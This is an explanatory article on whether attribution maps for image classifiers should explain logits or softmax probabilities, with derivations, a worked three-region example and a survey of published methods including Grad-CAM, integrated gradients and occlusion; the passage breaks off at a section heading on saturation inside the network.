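# Explaining image classifiers: should attribution maps target logits or softmax probabilities?

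## Class scores, the softmax and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "car". An attribution map shows how much each pixel or region of the image mattered for the result, usually as a heat map over the image. Many papers call it a saliency map. People use these maps to check whether a network relies on the object or the background, to debug wrong answers and, in fields like medical imaging, to judge how far to trust a prediction.

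An attribution map explains one number, the target score. The two obvious choices for a given class are the logit, an unbounded score that the network computes just before its last step, and the probability that the last step, the softmax, produces. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out that papers on attribution are often vague about which of the two they explain. The two can give different maps for the same image and network, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

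### From pixels to probabilities

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical design. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 small filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each position, which gives 96 grids of numbers, called feature maps. It then sets negative values to zero (called ReLU, for rectified linear unit) and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply similar operations to the output of the layer before, so their filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, and dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. Near the end, two layers combine information from all positions, and the second outputs a list of numbers, the image's features.

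A linear layer turns the features into one score per class. Write h for the list of features, and let each class c have its own list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, its bias. The score is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

In words: multiply each feature by the class's weight for it, add up the products, and add the bias. This score is the logit of class c. It can take any value, positive or negative. (In statistics the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. A network's logit for a class is in general a different number from the log-odds of that class's probability, despite the shared name.)

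The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. A larger logit always means a larger probability, so the softmax preserves the ranking of the classes. However, z_c uses only the weights and bias of class c, whereas p_c depends on the logits of all the classes. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, process the image differently in their earlier layers but commonly also end with a linear layer and a softmax.

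### A classifier with three regions

Consider a classifier small enough for a reader to check every number by hand. Its image has three regions, fur, face and grass, each with the input value 1. There are no earlier layers, so the three values serve directly as the features, and all biases are zero. The three classes have these weights:

| Class | Fur | Face | Grass | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
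| Cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.876 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.118 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |

Because every input is 1, each logit is the sum of a row of weights: 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for cat, 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 for dog, and 1 for car. The exponentials of 6, 4 and 1 are about 403.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to about 460.7. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities. The prediction is "cat", with a probability of about 0.88. Fur adds 3 to the logits for both cat and dog, the face adds 2 for cat alone, and grass adds 1 for all three classes.

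### The two training losses

In a real network nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over a large set of labelled images, so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. The most common loss for classification, according to Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, is cross-entropy. For an image whose correct class is t, it is

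L_CE = −log p_t

with the natural logarithm. If the correct label in the example is cat, the loss is −log 0.876, or about 0.13, and it would fall towards zero as the probability of cat approached 1.

Binary cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. It replaces the softmax with the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other logits:

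L_BCE = −log σ(z_t) − Σ_{k≠t} log(1 − σ(z_k))

Researchers have mostly used this loss for images that can have several labels, but Li and colleagues also cite a growing number of uses where each image has only one.

### Gradients and five ways to draw a map

Many attribution methods are based on the gradient of a score, which is the list of the score's derivatives with respect to each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a neural network, a single backward pass computes all of these derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels.

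Sensitivity is easy to confuse with contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a linear forecast of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the forecast is more sensitive to the second investment, where an extra euro adds 10 euros rather than 1.05. But if the investor holds 1,000 euros in the first and 10 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 euros to the forecast and the second only 100. Both measures are correct, and attribution methods differ in which one they are meant to compute.

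The simplest method is the plain gradient map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's three colour channels and kept the largest absolute value. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its signed derivative. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if that input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function, like the investment forecast.

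*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of on pixels. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight per map. It then sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper), but it usually shows well where an object is.

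Integrated gradients compares an image with a baseline, which for photographs is often a plain black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiply each input's average gradient by the change in that input. They found that 20 to 300 steps along the line were enough in practice. The method satisfies what they call completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score. For example, a function of one variable might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map would give x no importance. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change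 of 2 in x gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the function.

Occlusion uses no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability fell wherever the square covered something important. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The results depend on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues tried different sizes on one image, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

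### Every map needs a target score

Write S_c for whichever score of class c a map is to explain, x_i for the value of input i, and A_k for the k-th feature map. The five methods then look like this:

| Method | What it computes for class c | Score in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | absolute value of ∂S_c/∂x_i | Logit |
| Gradient times input | x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i | Logit, after centring |
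| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σ_k a_k A_k), where a_k is the average of ∂S_c/∂A_k | Logit |
| Integrated gradients | (x_i − baseline value) × average of ∂S_c/∂x_i along the path | Probability |
| Occlusion | S_c of the image − S_c with region i covered | Probability |

"After centring" means that Shrikumar and colleagues first subtracted the average over all classes from each weight in the last layer, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. So the five methods did not start from a common convention, and the formula in every row works whether S_c is the cat's logit of 6 or its probability of 0.876. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM accepts any differentiable output, including a word in a caption. The choice cannot be based on the predicted label either, since the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

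The choice of target affects the total that a map divides among the inputs. In the three-region example, integrated gradients can use a baseline in which all three inputs are zero, where every logit is 0 and every probability is one third. By completeness, the attributions for cat must then add up to 6 if the target is the logit, and to about 0.54 if it is the probability.

The usual case for the logit is that it can still respond to changes in the image when the model is confident. A probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so its gradient shrinks towards zero. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended the score before the softmax for this reason. A decade later, *GAUGE* (2026), which deals with classifiers that combine several kinds of input, gives the same reason for explaining the logit of the predicted class.

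The argument for probabilities is that users read them and the loss is computed from them. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) note that one can treat the logits as a classifier's real output and the probabilities as a convenient way to present them, or treat the probabilities as the output and the logits as an intermediate step. They argue that, to be consistent, the first view would need a loss with target values for the logits themselves, which is not common practice. Even the standard software function that accepts logits applies a softmax internally before computing the cross-entropy. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities in general, but they make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and so accept the main argument for logits.

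No consensus has formed since. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still under debate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls logit gradients the more common option but explains the negative logarithm of the probability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the logit of the predicted class for both plain gradients and integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), published two months later, uses the probability by default, citing the original formulation of integrated gradients.

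## "Why this class?" and "why this class rather than another?"

Someone who asks why a network labelled an image "cat" may want to know which parts of the image look like a cat to the network, or why it answered "cat" rather than "dog". *Counterfactual based Saliency Map* (2023) illustrates the difference with a picture of a bird, asking why it is a hummingbird, why it is a nightingale, and why it is a hummingbird rather than a nightingale. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, write the general forms as "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?". They consider the second more natural when a network has made a mistake or scored two similar classes almost equally.

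We can use a map of the logit to answer the first question and a map of the probability to answer something close to the second. This difference comes from the derivative of the softmax.

### The gradient of a probability

Consider first how p_c responds to the logits themselves. If z_c rises slightly while the other logits stay fixed, both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax grow, and the quotient rule gives

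∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

If the logit of a rival class s rises instead, only the denominator grows, so p_c falls:

∂p_c/∂z_s = −p_c p_s

An input x_i can affect p_c through every logit at once. The chain rule adds up these effects, as Lerma and Lucas show:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c(1 − p_c) ∂z_c/∂x_i − p_c Σ_{s≠c} p_s ∂z_s/∂x_i

The probabilities of the rivals add up to 1 − p_c. Dividing each of them by that total gives the rival's share:

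a_s = p_s / (1 − p_c) = exp(z_s) / Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k)

These shares are a softmax over the rivals alone, and they add up to 1. Replacing p_s with (1 − p_c)a_s and taking out the common factor gives the identity on which most of the debate turns, where ∇ denotes the gradient:

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) [∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} a_s ∇z_s]

The probability map therefore differs from the logit map in two ways. First, the term in brackets is a contrast between the gradient of the target's logit and an average of the rivals' gradients, in which the strongest rivals count most. Second, the factor outside the brackets, p_c(1 − p_c), scales every pixel equally. Only the contrast can shift importance from one part of the image to another. The scale factor leaves the ranking of pixels within an image unchanged, but it shrinks the whole map toward zero when the model is confident.

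*ECSEL* (2026), which is about classifiers built from explicit equations, arranges the same terms differently. A feature raises p_c only if its effect on z_c exceeds its average effect on all the logits, weighted by class probability. Including class c in that average multiplies the difference by 1 − p_c but does not change its sign.

### The three regions again

In the classifier with three regions, the logit map for cat is simply the row of weights (3, 2, 1), and fur ranks first. For the probability map, the rivals' exponentials are about 54.6 for dog and 2.7 for car, so dog's share is 0.953 and car's is 0.047. The rest is subtraction and one multiplication:

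| | Fur | Face | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cat logit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted average for dog and car | 2.858 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast | 0.142 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrast × 0.109 (gradient of the cat probability) | 0.0155 | 0.218 | 0 |

The face now ranks first, with about 93 percent of the total. Grass gets no importance, because it adds 1 to all three logits. Lerma and Lucas point out that any input that raises every logit at the same rate has no effect on the probabilities. Fur keeps a little importance only because car, which has no weight on fur, holds about 5 percent of the rivals' combined probability.

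The logit map for dog, the runner-up, is (3, 0, 1), which matches the cat's logit map on fur and grass. The probability map for dog is about (0.002, −0.208, 0), nearly the cat's probability map with its signs reversed. Cat and dog together hold over 99 percent of the probability, so almost everything one gains comes from the other.

### Reasons to explain the logit

Simonyan and colleagues explained why they used the logit when describing a different technique, generating an artificial image that maximised a class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the optimisation to focus on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were "not visually prominent". They used the same unnormalised score for their saliency maps, without a separate argument.

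The reason does apply to maps. Suppose the example had a fourth region, a scratching post, with the value 1 and weights of 0 for cat, −2 for dog and 0 for car. It would lower the dog's logit from 4 to 2 and so raise the cat's probability from 0.876 to 0.976, while the cat's logit stayed at 6. A probability map would mark the post as important for "cat", while a logit map would give it zero. The logit map is right for a user who wants to see what the network detects as cat-like, but it omits part of the answer for a user who wants to know why the network predicted "cat".

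The failed images are weaker evidence, because the scale factor may have contributed to the failure. Simonyan and colleagues' network had 1,000 classes. When all of them are equally probable, the scale factor p_c(1 − p_c) is about 0.001, so the gradient is very small whatever the contrast contains.

In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) compared maps from before and after the softmax. They used a form of occlusion that fills each covered patch with samples that fit the surrounding pixels, rather than plain grey. They measured the change in the logit before the softmax and the change in the log-odds of the class's probability after it. Like the probability, the log-odds depend on the rival classes. They drew maps for the three top-scoring classes of AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

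When the three classes were similar, such as breeds of dog, the logit maps looked much alike and the softmax maps looked rather different. For one image of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps were similar because the same characteristics identify each kind. The softmax maps highlighted the ears, the feature that distinguished the three kinds.

Zintgraf and colleagues found a use for each map and did not say which was better, but they did identify a drawback of the probability map. A logit map shows the evidence for or against a single class. When covering a patch lowers a class's probability, however, the patch may have supported that class, or covering it may have made another class more likely, and the probability map alone does not show which. This difficulty arises in their example of a cockatoo, classified by a different network, GoogLeNet. The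 bird's face supported the prediction, but parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspected that the network took the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". Logit maps for both classes would test that explanation by showing whether the body lowers the cockatoo's logit or raises it less than the wolf's.

A probability map also depends on which other classes are on the list, even if the weights stay the same. If we remove "dog" from the example and keep every weight for cat and car, car is the only other class, the contrast becomes (3, 2, 0), and fur moves from near zero to first place. The logit map for cat is still (3, 2, 1). In practice, a network trained on a different list of classes would learn different weights, so its logit maps would probably change too.

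### Reasons to explain the probability

Wang and Wang (2022) make the fullest argument for contrasting classes in *Why Not Other Classes?* Drawing on work in philosophy and social science, they argue that someone who asks why an image belongs to class t usually means "why t, but not the others?" A map of a single logit contains no information about the other classes, so a region that matters greatly for t may matter just as much, or more, for another class.

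Their first proposition concerns classifiers with two classes, which engineers can build in two ways. One design has a single output z, and the sigmoid σ(z) gives the probability of the first class. The other has two outputs and a softmax. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_1) shows that

p_1 = exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2))) = σ(z_1 − z_2)

The difference between the two logits thus plays the same role as the one-output model's single logit. Wang and Wang prove that, on the same data, gradient descent on the two-output model drives the difference between its two lists of weights, w_1 − w_2, towards the single list that the one-output model learns.

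With only two classes, cat and dog, the softmax model with weights (3, 2, 1) for cat and (3, 0, 1) for dog gives the same probabilities for every image as a sigmoid model with weights (0, 2, 0). The sigmoid model's logit map is (0, 2, 0), so only the face matters. The softmax model's logit map for cat is (3, 2, 1), in which fur has the largest weight. Explaining the logits therefore gives two different explanations of identical behaviour. Explaining z_1 − z_2 in the softmax model removes this inconsistency. The contrast does the same when there are two classes, because the only rival has a share of 1.

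With more than two classes, there is no single difference to take. Wang and Wang propose the weighted contrast, which subtracts the average of the rivals' maps, weighted by the shares a_s, from the target's map. Earlier methods gave all rivals the same weight or subtracted only the strongest. The second proposition is that, for gradient methods, the weighted contrast equals the map for the probability up to the positive factor p_c(1 − p_c), as the identity above shows. A network with 1,000 classes therefore needs one backward pass from the probability instead of 1,000 passes from the logits.

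The third proposition is that the contrast gives the same map wherever in the network it is taken, provided the rule for passing importance back is linear. All classes share the earlier layers, and only the last linear layer treats them differently. Subtracting the rivals at the last layer and passing the result back therefore gives the same map as passing every class back separately and subtracting at the pixels. It also follows that a map computed from one logit loses the information about rivals at the last layer, and no earlier layer restores it.

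Wang and Wang's example is a photograph from CUB-200, a collection of pictures of 200 kinds of bird. The correct label is black-footed albatross, but the network gave that class a probability of only 0.221 and gave 0.731 to northern fulmar, a similar seabird. Grad-CAM maps computed from the two logits both highlighted the bird, so they don't explain why the network ranked the wrong class higher. Wang and Wang then blurred every pixel with a negative value in the albatross map. The probability of albatross fell below 0.05, whereas it should have risen if the map separated the two species, because the blurring would have removed evidence against albatross. When they repeated the procedure with the weighted contrast, the probability of albatross rose to 0.835 and that of fulmar fell to 0.002.

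One photograph is weak evidence of a general pattern, but it shows what the contrast can add when a network confuses two classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, saw a comparable pattern in bird photographs picked at random from those with a strong runner-up. The top two classes had similar logit maps but almost complementary weighted maps.

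Two of Wang and Wang's premises deserve some caution. The sources they cite on what people want from explanations are about explanation in general, not how people read heat maps. Also, a person who asks "why not Q?" often has a particular Q in mind, but in the weighted contrast the model's current probabilities determine the alternatives. In the three-region example, a user who wonders why the image is not a car gets an answer that is 95 percent about dogs. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps locate objects better, that probability maps bring out differences between classes better, and that the choice should depend on what the user needs.

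### What a contrastive map leaves out

A contrastive map can omit most of the object. In the example, fur contributes half of the cat's logit but barely appears in the probability map. Someone checking whether the classifier relies on the animal or the background would see only a face, and could wrongly infer that the classifier doesn't use the rest of the body.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) contains real images of this kind. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class's logit back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it according to how much each contributed. Iwana and colleagues started instead with the softmax derivatives, p_c(1 − p_c) for the target class c and −p_c p_s for each rival class s. For a photograph of a spider on its web, the map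 for "spider web" left out the spider almost entirely. People and buildings disappeared from the map for "submarine", and guitars and a chair disappeared from the map for "banjo".

The result is an excellent picture of where the web is, but it is less informative about how the network recognises webs. Spiders often sit on webs, so a network might well learn to use the spider as evidence for "spider web". A logit map is better for finding this shortcut, because if the spider's pixels raised the logits of the spider classes even more, the contrast would remove those pixels and the user would never learn about the shortcut.

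Iwana and colleagues also show their method doing poorly when the target object fills the whole frame and when it is only a minor part of the scene, as in a picture labelled "chocolate sauce". They attribute the second failure to the rival classes, whose negative contributions overwhelm those of the target.

Shared evidence can also affect the probability more than its gradient suggests. In the example, setting fur to zero lowers the logits to 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 1 for car. The cat's probability falls from 0.876 to 0.787, almost six times the drop that the gradient of 0.0155 would predict. The gradient describes small changes, for which dog is nearly the only competing class that matters. Removing fur entirely makes car as probable as dog, so fur had been keeping car's probability low.

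An experiment in *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) suggests the same. Its contrastive version of Grad-CAM takes the target class's gradient and removes the component along the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. The researchers masked the 5 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. On most networks the contrastive maps did about as well as ordinary ones, but on VGG-19 the average fall was 0.132 for the contrastive maps, against 0.154 and 0.147 for two non-contrastive methods related to Grad-CAM. The researchers suggest that when competing classes share much of their evidence, masking the shared regions can lower the network's confidence more than masking the distinctive ones.

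### When logit maps look the same for two classes

The opposite failure is a map that hardly depends on the class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied LRP to three well-known networks, starting from the logits. For each image, it compared maps for the three most probable classes and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

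Gu and colleagues trace the similarity between maps for different classes to the attribution method, which weakens it as an objection to explaining logits. In the backward pass, only neurons that were active in the forward pass can receive importance, and where the network kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood, only the neuron that supplied it can. These patterns depend on the image but not on the class being explained, so the maps for two classes can look alike even when their logits depend on the image in quite different ways. Gu and colleagues repaired the method by subtracting one map from another, which cancels the common pattern.

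Williamson and colleagues measured how much the maps for an image's top two classes overlap in Grad-CAM and related methods. They used images that the networks classified correctly and compared the top 5 percent of pixels in each map. They then tested whether the typical overlap was below one half, which is a lenient standard. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed this test on three of the four networks and passed on DenseNet-201. When they moved the computation on DenseNet-201 from the last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it, Grad-CAM failed there too. Since the target score was the same in both runs, part of the similarity between maps must come from the network and the layer used to compute them.

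Some similarity between the explanations for different classes is also correct. A beagle and an English foxhound look much alike, so a network that recognises both should use many of the same features. Visser and colleagues examined this pair in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. They broke its late features into ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, and computed how much each concept contributed to each breed's logit. Several important concepts raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled when the two breeds were compared. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

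Showing the two contributions side by side avoids the main weakness of each map. In the three-region example, fur would appear as +3 for cat and +3 for dog, and the face as +2 for cat alone. The cat's logit map omits the dog's +3. The probability map shows almost nothing for fur, so it barely distinguishes a network that relies on fur for both animals from one that ignores fur, although the two would behave very differently when shown a hairless cat.

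## What happens when the model is confident

The factor p_c(1 − p_c) in the gradient of a probability depends only on how confident the model is. It peaks at 0.25, when the probability is one half, and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The table also gives the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), which equal the class's logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits.

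| Probability p_c | Log-odds | p_c(1 − p_c) | Relative to p_c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | about 1/3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | about 1/25 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | about 1/2,500 |

At high confidence, each additional 2.3 units of log-odds shrinks the factor tenfold. A score that barely responds to its inputs is called saturated. The factor is the same for a probability of 0.0001 as for 0.9999, so when a model is highly confident in one class, the values in the probability maps for all the other classes shrink too. Such confidence is common because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises, even on images that the network already classifies correctly.

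### Five times the weights

Suppose we multiply every weight in the three-region classifier by 5. The logits become 30 for cat, 20 for dog and 5 for car, and the prediction is still "cat".

| | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 0.876 | 0.99995 |
| p_c(1 − p_c) | 0.109 | 0.000045 |
| Face: gradient of the cat logit | 2 | 10 |
| Face: gradient of the cat probability | 0.218 | 0.00045 |

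The face now adds 10 to the cat's logit instead of 2, and its logit gradient rises to match. Its probability gradient falls by a factor of about 480, because the contrast between cat and the competing classes grew fivefold while the scale factor shrank about 2,400-fold. A reader comparing the two classifiers would conclude from the logit gradients that the face matters more in the second, but from the probability gradients that it hardly matters there.

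For a single map, the shrinkage is harmless in exact arithmetic, because it is the same for every pixel and heat map software usually stretches the values to fill the colour range. The rescaled map in this example still changes slightly, but because of the contrast rather than the shrinkage. Car's share of the rivals' probability falls from 5 percent to almost zero, which reduces fur from 7 percent of the face's value to practically nothing.

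### Comparing and averaging images

The scale factor causes problems when someone combines maps from several images. Suppose a researcher averages the probability maps of 1,000 cat photographs to see what a network usually relies on. The contrast is equally large in all of them, but the network gives 999 photographs a probability of 0.9999 and one a probability of 0.5. That one photograph then supplies about 71 percent of the average. Rescaling each map before averaging would give the photographs equal weight, but it would also discard any real difference in the strength of the evidence.

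*GAUGE*, the multimodal classifier from August 2026, handles incomplete inputs, such as a heart scan without the accompanying table of patient data. A separate model fills in what is missing. GAUGE then scores each piece of the input, such as an image patch or a table entry, by estimating how much the output would change if zeros replaced that piece. A sigmoid turns each score into a gate between 0 and 1, and pieces with low gates have less influence on the final prediction. The sigmoid's threshold and steepness are the same for every input, so the scores need to be comparable across inputs.

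The researchers chose to differentiate the logit of the predicted class instead of the cross-entropy. The derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits are p_c − 1 for the predicted class and p_s for each rival. These all approach zero as the model becomes confident, while the derivative of a logit with respect to itself is always 1.

How much this matters depends on how GAUGE processes the scores. On two of its six benchmarks, where an input has only two or three pieces, it passes the raw scores to the sigmoid with an initial threshold of 0.5. Scores near zero would then give every piece a gate of about 0.38 at the start of fine-tuning, whatever its relative importance. On the other four, GAUGE first subtracts the input's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a shared scale factor unless the scores were extremely small. The researchers did not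 test GAUGE with cross-entropy in place of the logit, so the case for using the logit there is based on the derivation. When they omitted the standardisation on two heart-disease benchmarks, AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones) fell by 1.9 and 1.7 points. The raw scores in that test came from logits, so logit gradients can also vary in scale from one input to the next.

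### When the probability rounds to 1

Rounding can do worse than shrink a map. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, and adding less than half that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. To prevent overflow, standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before computing the softmax, which exposes the calculation to this limit. The winning class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and the other classes together contribute exp(−m), where m is the winner's log-odds.

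Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, shows that the rivals' contribution disappears from the sum at m = b ln 2, where b is the number of significant binary digits. This threshold is 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.996.

Beyond that point the computed p_c is exactly 1, so its derivative with respect to the target logit, p_c(1 − p_c), is exactly 0. The derivatives with respect to the other logits, −p_c p_s, remain nonzero because floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes the same failure, known as softmax collapse, in the standard implementations of both functions.

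The three-region classifier shows what this does to a map. Multiplying the original weights by 9 gives logits of 54, 36 and 9, and log-odds of 18 for cat. The weights for cat, dog and car are now 27, 27 and 0 on fur, 18, 0 and 0 on the face, and 9 each on grass. The backward pass multiplies each class's derivative by its weight and adds up the results:

| Derivative of the cat probability with respect to | Exact | With p_c rounded to 1 |
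|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 0 |
| Dog logit | −1.5 × 10^−8 | −1.5 × 10^−8 |
| Car logit | −2.9 × 10^−20 | −2.9 × 10^−20 |
| Fur | 7.7 × 10^−19 | −4.1 × 10^−7 |
| Face | 2.7 × 10^−7 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | −1.4 × 10^−7 |

The face, the only region that separates cat from dog, gets exactly zero. The remaining values are those of the dog's logit map with their signs reversed, multiplied by a tiny number. Stretching the map to fill the colour range would make the error look like a real result. A plain gradient map, which shows absolute values, would rank fur first.

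Maaz found the error in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, using 64-bit numbers and two logits, 0 and 37. The derivatives of the larger probability with respect to the two logits should have been equal and opposite, but PyTorch returned about −8.5 × 10^−17 and 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, at log-odds of around 88, the other classes' terms also become too small to represent, and the map goes blank.

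Barron and colleagues avoid the error by keeping the sum over the rival classes separate from the 1 and using a function that computes log(1 + x) accurately when x is tiny. Maaz found that an earlier version of their code failed on some extreme inputs, and they have since fixed it. Higher precision also helps, up to its own threshold. A logit map avoids the error because it doesn't use the softmax.

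Barron and colleagues say that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reports them in image classifiers trained for a very long time. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 for a million steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with an attack that changes pixels slightly in the direction given by the gradient of the loss. Late in training the attack began to fail, as if the network had become robust. The researchers then shrank the logits before computing the gradient, so that no two were more than 20 apart, and the attack succeeded on practically every image. The network had been vulnerable all along, but its computed gradients no longer showed which pixels to change. A saliency map drawn from those gradients would have been equally uninformative.

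That ResNet is an extreme case because it had no batch normalisation, a standard component that keeps a network's internal values in a moderate range. Language models reach the threshold more easily. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the error affected roughly 30 to 40 percent of tokens during training, many of them predictable formatting or programming syntax.

### Credit for redundant evidence

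Saturation also affects methods that divide a change in output among the input features instead of taking a gradient at one point. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced one such method, DeepLIFT. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blank image, and passes the differences back through the network. As with integrated gradients, the contributions add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference.

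Shrikumar and colleagues argue for the logit using a sigmoid output σ(x_1 + x_2) and a reference of zero for both inputs, where the output is 0.5. If x_1 = 50 and x_2 = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x_1 gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the output is still almost exactly 1 and each input gets 0.25, so x_1's credit halves even though its value has doubled. Explaining the logit instead would give x_1 a score of 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. They consider the probability's attributions misleading when someone compares scores across inputs.

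Occlusion attributes almost none of the probability to either input when both are 100, because setting either one to zero leaves the output at almost exactly 1.

The three-region classifier has a similar limit. With a baseline of zeros, the cat's probability starts at one third, so its attributions cannot add up to more than two thirds. Multiplying the weights by 5 raises the total attribution for the probability from 0.54 to only 0.67, while the total for the logit rises from 6 to 30.

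These attributions are all calculated correctly. The probability did rise by only 0.5, and splitting the credit is reasonable when either of two inputs would have been enough. But the attributions can mislead a user who reads them as the strength of the evidence. A cat's face could get less credit when the photograph also shows a distinctive tail, even if the face adds the same amount to the logit either way.

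### Is a near-zero gradient wrong?

A defender of probability maps can reply that the tiny gradient is accurate. In the classifier with weights multiplied by 5, dimming the face by 10 percent lowers the cat's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.99988. No small change to any region would alter the prediction, so a user who wants to know how stable the prediction is should see small numbers. The logit gradient does not show this stability, because it would be 10 for every image, including one on which cat and dog were tied.

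However, users often want to know how much a region contributed in total. Removing the face altogether lowers the cat's probability to 0.50, a drop about 1,100 times as large as the gradient of 0.00045 predicts. Plain gradients describe the output only at one input, not over a range of inputs, which Shrikumar and colleagues regard as a limitation. The logit gradient does better here because it correctly predicts that the cat's logit will fall by 10.

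This is as much a reason to change the method as to change the target score. Occlusion would find the drop to 0.50 while still explaining the probability. So would methods that average gradients along a path from a baseline, which *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) extends to a network's inner layers. Another option is to explain the log-odds, which keeps the plain gradient and the contrast between classes. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish at high confidence, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out for language models.

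### Saturation inside the network

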